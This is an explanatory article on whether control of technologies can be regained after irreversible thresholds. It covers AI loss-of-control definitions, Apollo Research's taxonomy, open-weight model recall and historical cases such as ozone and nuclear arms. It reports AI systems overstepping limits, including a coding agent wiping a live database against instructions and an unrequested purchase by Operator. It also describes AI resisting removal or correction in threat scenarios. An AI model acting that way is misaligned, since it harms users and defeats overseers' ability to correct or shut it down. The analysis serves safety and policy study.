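# Can control of advanced technology be regained after an irreversible threshold?

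## What does it mean to lose control of a technology beyond recovery?

People lose control of a technology when those responsible for it can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Operators and governments have often regained control after losing it. Whether they always could with technologies as powerful as advanced artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons or engineered organisms is part of a wider dispute about how fast such technologies should develop. Supporters of acceleration want development to go as fast as possible and do not want long-term risks to hold it back, because delay postpones the benefits and, in their view, societies mostly learn to handle harms by experiencing them. Others want boundaries, meaning limits fixed in advance that developers may not cross, or may cross only after meeting stated conditions. They think some mistakes leave nobody able to correct them, so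 learning by error fails where it matters most. Accelerationists can accept that some losses of control would be final but still think them too unlikely or too remote to justify delay, while defenders of boundaries can accept that people correct most mistakes and want limits only around the exceptions. Both sides therefore need a way to tell which losses would be permanent.

People control a technology if they can direct it, correct it and stop it without causing unacceptable harm. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists shutting down power and industrial production among the last-resort measures against an AI system outside human control, and warns that the loss of power could endanger people on life support. A government that can stop a system only in that way has very little control over it.

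A loss is recoverable if some available action could undo it, even if doing so would be slow and take great resources. An irreversible threshold is a point after which nobody can restore an earlier state, or restoring it would take too long or require too many resources to be practical. Losing control does not always mean crossing such a threshold. A driver who skids on a wet road, for example, may regain control of the truck two seconds later. But regaining control does not repair the damage done in the meantime. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare this to stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall, which does not stand the fallen pieces up again.

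### What people want back, and at what price

Whether a loss is irreversible depends on whether people want to recover the thing itself or what it did. Suppose the last tortoise of an island species dies. Nobody alive can bring the species back, even with a larger budget, though frozen cells might let a later generation try. But a conservationist who wants to keep the island's forest going can ship in a related tortoise that eats the same fruit and spreads the same seeds.

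Someone who publishes a secret can delete the page but not the copies other people have made. The owner of a published password can change it, but a published weapon design matters for as long as the weapon works. The nearest case in AI is the open-weight model, whose weights (the learned numbers that a computer needs to run it) anyone can download. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, write that the risks of a model spread "internationally and irreversibly" after such a release, and that users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. They also recommend building up society's defences against misuse. Such defences may restore some of the safety that secrecy provided, even though nobody can make the weights secret again.

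A dam is physically the easiest of these cases to reverse. Engineers know how to take one down, and the river would run again. But a town has grown on the dry land below the dam, farms draw on the reservoir and factories use the power, so nobody removes it. This is entrenchment, the growth of investments, habits and interests around a technology that makes it costly to change. Enough entrenchment produces lock-in, a state that persists because every way out is closed or too costly. Whether the dam is locked in depends on who is trying to remove it. A fishing village upstream could never do so, while a national government could do it in a few years if it paid to move the town. The answer can also change with time. Once silt has filled the reservoir and repairs cost more than the power earns, removing the dam may become cheaper than keeping it.

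A claim that a step is irreversible is incomplete until its author states what people would want back, who would restore it, by when and at what cost. Every data centre has a power switch, so AI can be removed in the same sense as the dam can, but that does not settle whether anyone would use the switch.

These qualifications stop mattering in an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Stix and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord for this notion. After extinction, nobody would be left to restore anything. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which applies accident analysis to AI, also counts the durable disempowerment of humanity and a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from as existential. Most irreversible losses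 are not existential, as the tortoise shows. Gruetzemacher notes that even a permanent loss of control to AI would not always end in extinction or catastrophe. He expects the outcomes to vary in severity, with most of them worse than people would have chosen.

### How official definitions treat recovery

Official and expert definitions of AI loss of control differ on whether the loss must be irrecoverable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's Code of Practice, which providers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its definition, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they could regain that ability. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also sets no condition about recovery,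 and lists behaviour contrary to instructions among several forms of loss.

In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by contrast, Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts reserve the term for hypothetical future scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Casper and colleagues keep that phrase in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Stix and colleagues observe that the phrase is ambiguous because it leaves open whether a very difficult and expensive recovery would still count as a path. The phrase also describes only what people can see at the time, and they may later find a path they had missed. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, instead describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition includes recoverable losses of control if recovery would be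 extremely costly.

Gruetzemacher's scheme separates losses of control where recovery is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. In the first case, governments need a plan for containing the system and removing the threat. In the second, only work done beforehand can help. He argues that such work can move a case from impossible to extremely costly, for instance by fitting power stations with shutdown devices that only people can physically operate. If he is right, people can shift the threshold of irreversibility by preparing for a loss of control.

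The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, comes closest to defining irreversibility as the inability to restore an earlier state. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, quotes the institute's definition, which includes the operator's inability to "revert the system to a previous safe state". The study also treats loss of control as a matter of degree. One practitioner interviewed for it complained that the term covers a very wide spectrum, and at the mild end a chatbot that gets round a guardrail would technically qualify.

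These differences in definition affect the argument about acceleration because they determine what counts as evidence. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. On a literal reading of the EU Code, its users lost control and easily regained it. A long record of such episodes would support the view that people can deal with problems as they arise. Under the Safety Report's definition, the episode was not a loss of control, and in July 2026 Casper and colleagues still judged AI systems not capable enough to cause one. However, this narrower definition excludes every easy recovery, so the claim that loss of control is hard to reverse becomes true by definition and is not an empirical finding.

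### Apollo Research's taxonomy

Stix and colleagues tried to bring order to these definitions by looking at what researchers describe when they write about loss of control in concrete terms. They sort events along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing further unintended actions by the AI system and halting the damage already under way. Three classes result:

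- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. An example is OpenAI's agent Operator making a purchase without asking, when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the research organisation RAND, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal; people eventually pull the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
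- Strict loss of control covers events of the greatest severity that nobody can ever undo, human extinction above all.

To place real examples on the axes, the team reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that explained in some causal detail how an AI system could bring about an outcome, and kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions, including the EU Code's and the Safety Report's. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate its economic damage. For six of these they found a published estimate for the same or a very similar event, and for the other six they made their own rough calculations.

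Because the damage estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, Stix and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, with each event placed at 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). They set the lower boundary of loss of control at $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. This is the $1 billion threshold, adjusted for inflation, at which a 2011 US government assessment classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe. Eight scenarios fell into the bounded class, four into the strict class (all of them human extinction) and none into deviation. Stix and colleagues conclude that "loss of control" in the literature does not refer to minor failures of present-day AI.

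The method provides much less information about recovery than the graph suggests. The team had no separate measure of persistence and used the same dollar figure for both axes. They defend this by arguing that longer disruptions generally cost more, and they consider the two roughly equivalent for these 12 cases. But it puts every scenario on the graph's diagonal, so the graph cannot show a catastrophe that ends within a week as both severe and brief. A cheap but permanent loss, like the dam in a poor valley, would be classed as a deviation, which is by definition easy to contain.

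The selection of scenarios also introduces distortions. The authors acknowledge that extinction is unusually simple to quantify, so it may be over-represented among the concrete cases. They left out gradual human disempowerment because its outcomes are too uncertain, although it is one of the main ways a loss could be permanent without killing anyone. They found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe and drew that boundary for illustration. They also don't estimate how likely any scenario is. Eight of the 12 scenarios are recoverable, but that proportion reflects what researchers have written and doesn't give the odds of recovering from a real event. The taxonomy is still useful as vocabulary because it separates a large loss that people could reverse from one that they could not.

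### Control as the ability to reach goals

All these definitions concern whether people can still command the machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; a wide enough range of responses to cope with whatever disturbs the plan; and subordinate goals that do not conflict with higher ones. Control is therefore always relative to a person or group and to a level of goal. When the Titanic sank, the captain lost his ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and missed their arrival date but still achieved the higher-level goal of reaching America.

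On this account, people often regain control by repairing whatever failed or by changing a lower goal to save a higher one, as a traveller stuck in traffic does by booking a later flight. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI system, saw quality fall in unusual cases and went back to hiring people. Klarna could have switched the system off at any time, but it had lost the ability to serve its customers well and needed staff to get that back. A loss becomes permanent when it spreads from lower goals to a higher one that can no longer be achieved by any other means, as when the skidding truck kills its driver.

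With this change of focus, regaining command of an AI system is neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery. People might never regain command of the system yet keep everything they cared about, if they could work around it. They might also have a working off switch but be unable to go back, because the skills and institutions that did the work before have withered. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, and Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fabricated evidence. So broad a definition makes loss of control commonplace, and they accept that it has existed for a long time. The definition also lets people recover control by changing their goals, so a population that has learned to want only what it can still get would seem to be in control. Chin and colleagues count it as a failure when a new goal damages a higher one, but applying that test requires somebody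 to remember the higher goals.

### Sudden and gradual losses, and losses to other people

Control can be lost suddenly or gradually, though the word "threshold" suggests a single moment. Barrett and colleagues distinguish decisive loss of control, an open and rapid takeover by an AI system, from accumulative loss, in which threats and weaknesses build up until some trigger tips the balance. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when they lost it, especially in advance. Similarly, the town below the dam grew house by house, and no single house made removal impossible. A gradual loss may have no clear point at which to draw a threshold, but it leaves more time to notice and turn back, if people are still able to.

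It also matters who has control afterwards. The Safety Report's definition requires that AI systems operate outside *anyone's* control, so it excludes an AI system that obeys a small group perfectly, even if everyone else were helpless. In defence, the term has long also covered losing control to someone else. Stix and colleagues found it used for an adversary's seizure of an autonomous or nuclear weapon. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery driver who steals his load, so that the company loses control of the truck while the driver still has full control of it.

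Losing control of a technology to other people calls for different remedies than losing control to machines. Bargaining, law and force can work on rulers and thieves, who also grow old. It is far less certain that anything comparable would work on a rogue AI, a system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. The two kinds of loss can also overlap, since Casper and colleagues count a deliberate human decision to release a highly autonomous system among the routes to loss of control. Such a decision could affect people who had no part in it. Stix and colleagues point out that events in one country, or a handful, could set off a strict loss of control that would be permanent for every country.

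## Why does control become harder as a technology spreads?

To prevent a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this rarely happens. Early in development, people can change the technology easily, but they know too little about its effects to justify interfering. Once the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

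*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now everyone can see the effects, but changing the car means changing many other things that have grown up around it.

### Keeping decisions correctable

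Collingridge did not think better forecasting could solve this, because he believed that people who decide about a new technology act in ignorance and cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone put odds on them. He advised them to expect mistakes and make decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only a little damage, which they can undo at small expense.

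According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought certain qualities make it possible to correct a wrong decision about a technology. One is flexibility, which means keeping several options open. Another is a low control cost, his term for the cost of applying a remedy once a decision has turned out wrong. If nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less money when they abandon them. He also favoured technologies that are insensitive to error, where a wrong choice leaves people only slightly worse off than the right one would.

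An electricity company that expects demand to grow can build either one huge power station or twenty small ones. If demand stalls after five years, the company can cancel the small stations it has not started, but a half-built huge one produces nothing. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. He also described how planners can hide a mistake from themselves. They fear shortages, so they forecast high demand and build for it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, which makes the forecast look correct.

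Croy objects that correctability has a cost that nobody can estimate early on. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because people had neither the foresight nor the instruments. If prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge believed, developers cannot know whether their future mistakes will be serious enough to justify the expense. Croy adds that when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible approach may be more reasonable. He would settle for including some correctable options among those under development, and insisting on more once experience shows where the dangers lie.

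This is a good objection to a rule that every technology should be correctable, but a weaker one to a rule about particular irreversible steps. Collingridge argued that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world, and sometimes they can. For example, a developer knows before publishing a file that nobody will be able to recall it, whatever it turns out to do. But Croy is right that the developer still needs some idea of the possible harm to decide whether being unable to recall the file matters.

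### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology can become hard to displace even if nobody plans it and every user chooses sensibly. He set out his model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, two new technologies, A and B, serve the same purpose. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each picks one technology and keeps it. The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for instance because engineers learn from experience and improve it.

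Take an adopter who prefers A. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, this adopter gets

- a + r·n_A from choosing A
- b + r·n_B from choosing B

where a is greater than b and r is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. The adopter will abandon A when b + r·n_B exceeds a + r·n_A, which happens once B's lead, n_B − n_A, exceeds (a − b)/r. With a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.1, that lead is 2/0.1, or 20 adopters. At exactly 20 the adopter is indifferent, and at 21 B is the better choice even for someone who likes A more.

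Suppose half of all adopters prefer A, the other half prefer B equally strongly, and they arrive in random order. While neither technology is more than 20 ahead, people follow their own tastes, so each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. Once either technology is 21 ahead, everyone who arrives afterwards chooses it and its lead only grows. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note on the model, calls this "a point of no return".

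Chance decides which technology wins. If indifferent adopters follow their own taste, the probability that A wins when it leads by x adopters is (x + 21)/42. That is 50% at the start, 74% with a lead of 10 and 98% with a lead of 20. On average, it takes 441 adopters to determine the winner. An observer who knew everyone's preferences, but not the order in which people would arrive, could predict that one technology would take the whole market but not which one.

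Reversing the outcome also costs more with every adopter. When A is 21 ahead, someone who prefers B gains only 0.1 by choosing A, so a subsidy slightly above 0.1 would bring them back to B. When A is 100 ahead, that subsidy has to exceed 8, and winning over someone who prefers A takes more than 12. Arthur concludes that small subsidies to the losing technology achieve nothing after lock-in, while a large one can shift the market and drive the winner out. A government willing to pay enough can therefore reverse this kind of lock-in.

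Arthur's examples include the direction in which clock hands turn. Some early clocks ran anticlockwise, among them the Uccello clock of 1433 in Florence cathedral, but that convention disappeared after about 1550. Two competing technologies can, however, share the market if the gains from wider use run out, and they will share it if wider use makes each one less attractive, as when hydroelectric companies run out of good dam sites. The model's payoffs cover only what adopters receive, so harm to anyone else does not affect their choices, and the model includes no government that might ban both technologies.

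### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes studied organisations that, unlike Arthur's adopters, lobby, advertise and sit on regulatory boards. In *Technological Momentum*, Hughes (1994) uses "momentum" for the tendency of a large technological system to keep going in the same direction as it grows. Companies, governments and consumers have put money and effort into the system and often believe in it, so they find it much easier to improve parts of it than to replace the whole. He offered the idea as a middle way between the views that technology determines society and that society determines technology. Whether technology or society has the greater influence depends partly on how old the system is.

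Hughes's main example is the Electric Bond and Share Company, which General Electric founded in 1905. The company controlled many American electric utilities through its shareholdings, and it financed, managed and engineered their construction projects. General Electric learned from it what equipment the utilities needed and then supplied that equipment. Hughes also counts the university departments that did research for the company as parts of the system, and some of the state regulators if the company greatly influenced their members. If it did, some people with legal authority to correct the system were also helping to keep it going.

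Outsiders have more influence over a system while it is young. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from the 1980s, Hughes said the British held back large electricity networks for many years because they valued their local governments and the networks did not fit local boundaries. But momentum is a metaphor, and Hughes offers no way to measure it. It helps explain why a system kept going, but a government cannot use it to work out how much pressure would stop one.

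### Five mechanisms and what recovery would require

Collingridge, Arthur and Hughes mostly explain how a technology becomes entrenched because people depend on it or because interest groups defend it. People can also lose control of a technology because it resists correction, because they cannot unlearn how to make it, or because it multiplies. Regaining control requires something different in each case.

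People who depend on a technology would suffer if it disappeared, even if they dislike it. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's concept, gives the example of the American car. Builders put up remote suburbs for people with cars and cities dismantled their public transport, so daily life in most places now requires driving. Regaining control means building a substitute before withdrawing the technology. That can take decades, and it becomes harder if the people who knew the old way have retired.

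A technology's owners, workers and suppliers defend it because they would lose by a change, even if its users could manage without it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone. The beneficiaries therefore organise sooner. Experts can also be among the defenders. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s one leading authority on lead in the environment dominated the field, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. To regain control, reformers need independent research and enough political support to outvote the defenders, or enough money to buy them out. A buyout cannot end dependence on the technology, because commuters, for example, still have to get to work after they are compensated.

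A technology may also actively resist correction. Some malicious software already does this crudely by disabling the antivirus program that would remove it. An advanced AI system might go much further if it could work out its operators' plans and act first. Recovery would then depend on safeguards installed beforehand, such as the hand-operated shutdown devices that Gruetzemacher proposes, and on the system being unable to persuade people not to use them. Unlike the other obstacles, this one can adapt to each attempt at recovery.

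Nobody can take back dangerous knowledge, such as how to produce a nerve agent, once it has spread. Regaining control then depends on restricting something else people need to use it, like precursor chemicals, enriched uranium or specialised machines. That works only while those things stay scarce and traceable. Closing a weapons laboratory can still set a programme back by years, because practical skill is lost more easily than a published formula, but anyone who wants to start again will have the formula.

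Control becomes harder as copies multiply. If a computer worm or an engineered microbe doubles every day, a ten-day delay leaves 1,024 times as many copies to deal with. People may not have to find every copy of something that reproduces by itself, because it will die out if they can reduce its reproduction until each copy leaves fewer than one successor on average. Files spread only when a person or a program copies them, so law and persuasion can do something to limit them. But files do not die out in the same way, because one forgotten disk is enough to restart the spread.

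### Recalling an open AI model

Open-weight AI models show how widely a technology can be copied. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Alibaba had released more than 460 models, and by its own count other people had made over 300,000 derivatives (modified versions). Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, people added 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of the year.

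These numbers overstate the danger in two ways. One company's servers may download the same file thousands of times, so 3 billion downloads does not mean 3 billion users or even 3 billion lasting copies. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) also reports that 83% of all downloads in the site's history were of models with fewer than a billion weights, which are far smaller than the most capable ones. But the counts leave out copies that people share privately.

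Suppose a developer finds out a month after releasing a model that it gives real help to someone making a pathogen. The developer can delete the model's files from its own page, Hugging Face can delete them and any derivatives it can identify, and cloud companies can stop running the model for customers. These steps would stop a good deal of casual use. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of the collections of files on Hugging Face receive 99.2% of the downloads, so closing a few pages can cut off most of the traffic. But these steps don't remove copies on private disks, and anyone who has one can post it again under another name.

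A government could go further and ban possession, but only within its own territory. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads at 41% over the past year. It also found that about half of all downloads on the site are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country. A worldwide recall would need cooperation from the US and Chinese governments and from many people whom neither could easily find.

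A recall is most likely to work for the largest models, because they need racks of expensive chips to run at a useful speed. Fewer people can use them, and inspectors might find heavy users through data centres. A recall within hours of release might catch most copies. But storing a model takes only disk space, so an owner can keep a copy until the hardware gets cheaper. After that, only defences against misuse remain, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

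With cars, governments had decades in which change gradually grew more expensive. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses within days most of its ability to recall the model, whether or not anyone has seen any harm. Following Collingridge, a developer could first offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access, and publish the weights later if it finds nothing alarming. This would catch some mistakes, but publishing the weights would still be just as irreversible. Many users are drawn to open weights because no company can take away a model they already have.

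### Criticisms of the dilemma

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, argue that the dilemma rests on three assumptions that no longer hold well. The first is that technologies move in a line from research to market, with an early and a late stage, though Collingridge is vague about when either begins. The second is that factual prediction is the only knowledge that counts. The third is that outsiders such as politicians control a technology, which leaves out the researchers who shape it from within.

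Liebert and Schmidt argue that much modern science pursues practical purposes from the start, so people can debate those purposes long before they can predict the effects. Such debate is useful for AI, where several companies openly aim to automate AI research itself. It is less useful for side effects such as lead in the air, which nobody in 1908 was trying to cause. Liebert and Schmidt also note that taking the criteria in Collingridge's remedy seriously might mean developing no new technologies at all.

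Genus and Stirling are more concerned with how other people use Collingridge's work. Writers on responsible innovation, a movement to bring public values into research early, constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his analysis of competition, expert dogmatism and scale, which explains why institutions choose inflexible technologies. A reader who knows only the dilemma might take him for a fatalist, although he devoted much of his work to ways out of it. Genus and Stirling also criticise Collingridge for wanting the people affected by a technology to have a say without explaining how to identify them or how they could prevail against powerful opponents. They doubt, too, whether the small steps he favoured suit a problem like climate change, which calls for fast and sweeping action.

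*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against forty years of regulation and finds it too pessimistic. A new technology often carries familiar risks, as when a new industrial process emits chemicals that scientists already understand. Where accidents are rare and hard to predict, as in aviation and nuclear power, engineers have built in several layers of protection, and there are few enough operators for regulators to watch them closely. Reformers commonly lose the first political fights but do better later, as the harm becomes more obvious and reducing it gets cheaper. The article counts this late correction as a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly before the rules are in place.

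## What does history show about regaining control?

People have regained almost complete control of some dangerous technologies, partial control of others, and no control of a few. Seven well-documented cases, from industrial chemicals to a computer worm, show what people recovered, how long it took and what hindered them.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made refrigerators and spray cans cheap and safe to use. But they break up high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which restricts production of CFCs and similar chemicals. Every country has since ratified it. The treaty's Ozone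 Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

Ozone is recovering slowly even though production of the chemicals that destroy it has ended, because those already in the air last for decades. The amount over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way to what it was before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. It also cites the official 2022 assessment, which projected that under current policies ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica (79 years after the treaty), 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. More recently, researchers cited in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimated that the hole will recover by the 2070s. The full 2026 assessment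 is due at the end of the year.

One year's ozone hole is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026, unusual winds around Antarctica produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring by the US agencies NASA and NOAA (2026). Their scientists estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

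The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. This gap seemed unimportant in 1987 because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of feedstock would leak, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues' *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). Feedstock use has grown by 163% since 2000, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the resulting delay to ozone recovery in the middle latitudes at about seven years.

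Richer countries use a common fund to pay poorer ones to switch chemicals. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier funding. Industry replaced CFCs with HCFCs and then with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so governments had to agree in 2016 to cut HFCs as well.

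Cheating is fairly easy to detect because the gases mix into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But detection requires funding for instruments, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) relays a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. The Ozone Secretariat reports that governments at the November meeting discussed an unexplained gap between reported and measured emissions of the potent greenhouse gas HFC-23. They could not agree on plans for new monitoring stations or measures against illegal trade.

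### Nuclear weapons after the Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government proposed giving them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an international authority would have owned the facilities and materials needed for bombs, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied that all countries should ban the weapons first and discuss controls later. The Americans would not give up their bombs before controls existed, and the Soviet government would not admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs.

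The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Papers from Stalin's archive, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, make it doubtful that better diplomacy would have helped. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it.

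The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, and after that governments could only try to limit a technology that rivals already had. The number of warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and stood at 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of this 83% fall came in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. Russia earned money from some of the disposal by selling the uranium from roughly 20,000 warheads to the United States as fuel for power stations.

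The cuts to nuclear arsenals removed excess weapons but did not restore the world of 1945. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and about 2,100 warheads are ready for use at short notice. The United States also keeps roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from warheads it has taken apart. The reductions may now be ending. The last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. The number of warheads available to armed forces fell to a low of 9,272 in 2017 and has since risen to 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects the total including retired warheads to start growing too, according to its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

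### South Africa's warheads

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. By 1989 it had six finished bombs and parts for a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in early 1990. Within about eighteen months technicians had melted down the cores, and the country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

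De Klerk did not admit until March 1993 that the bombs had existed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then established that no bombs were missing by comparing years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium in store. They also watched workers fill in the shafts dug for underground tests. Dismantling was cheap compared with the programme, which de Klerk said had cost roughly 800 million rand.

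South Africa's government had built the bombs out of fear of Soviet and Cuban forces in southern Africa. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the weapons de Klerk gave up offered little protection and brought diplomatic isolation. Some historians add that the white government did not want to leave the weapons to a successor led by the African National Congress.

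The recovery was nearly complete, but South Africa kept the weapons-grade uranium, enough for several new bombs. In 2007 armed men broke into the site where it was stored and shot an employee, though they did not reach the uranium.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. One of them, Paul Berg of Stanford University, combined DNA from a virus suspected of causing cancer with genes from a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) quotes the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who wrote of "the awesome irreversibility of what is being contemplated". Nobody had yet lost control of an altered microbe, but critics feared that one would escape, spread and be impossible to recall.

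In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments, and laboratories complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 more than 100 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under restrictions that depended on the danger of each experiment. The most dangerous ones required airlocks and special ventilation. Because microbes can't be recalled once they escape, researchers also had to use ones so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later. The moratorium delayed research by some months, and the restrictions required spending on safer buildings.

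Nautilus credits the biologists' caution for the lack of any disaster since. But most of the experiments may never have been dangerous, and no epidemic followed when the rules became looser, so the lack of disasters could be due to either the caution or the low risk.

Asilomar also worked among people who had little reason to cheat. They published their results, depended on the same public funders and could expect to resume their research soon. At about the same time, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that used genetic engineering to develop more dangerous pathogens for weapons. The moratorium did not bind Biopreparat or lead to its discovery.

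### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades warlords were using thousands of them in battle. Then their use declined. The ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi confiscated weapons from peasants in 1588, and the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, required gunmakers to have an official licence. Guns threatened a social order in which only samurai fought, because a peasant could learn in a few weeks to use one well enough to kill a samurai.

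Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized the story of Japan as an advanced society that chose to abandon a superior weapon for more than two centuries. Historians have since rejected much of this account. In 2009, David Howell showed that villagers kept large numbers of guns, mostly to frighten off boar and deer, and that officials treated these as farm tools. Domains also continued to train gunners. Both the government and the rebels used firearms in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. Japan then had almost no wars for two hundred years, which would have reduced demand for guns even without a policy against them.

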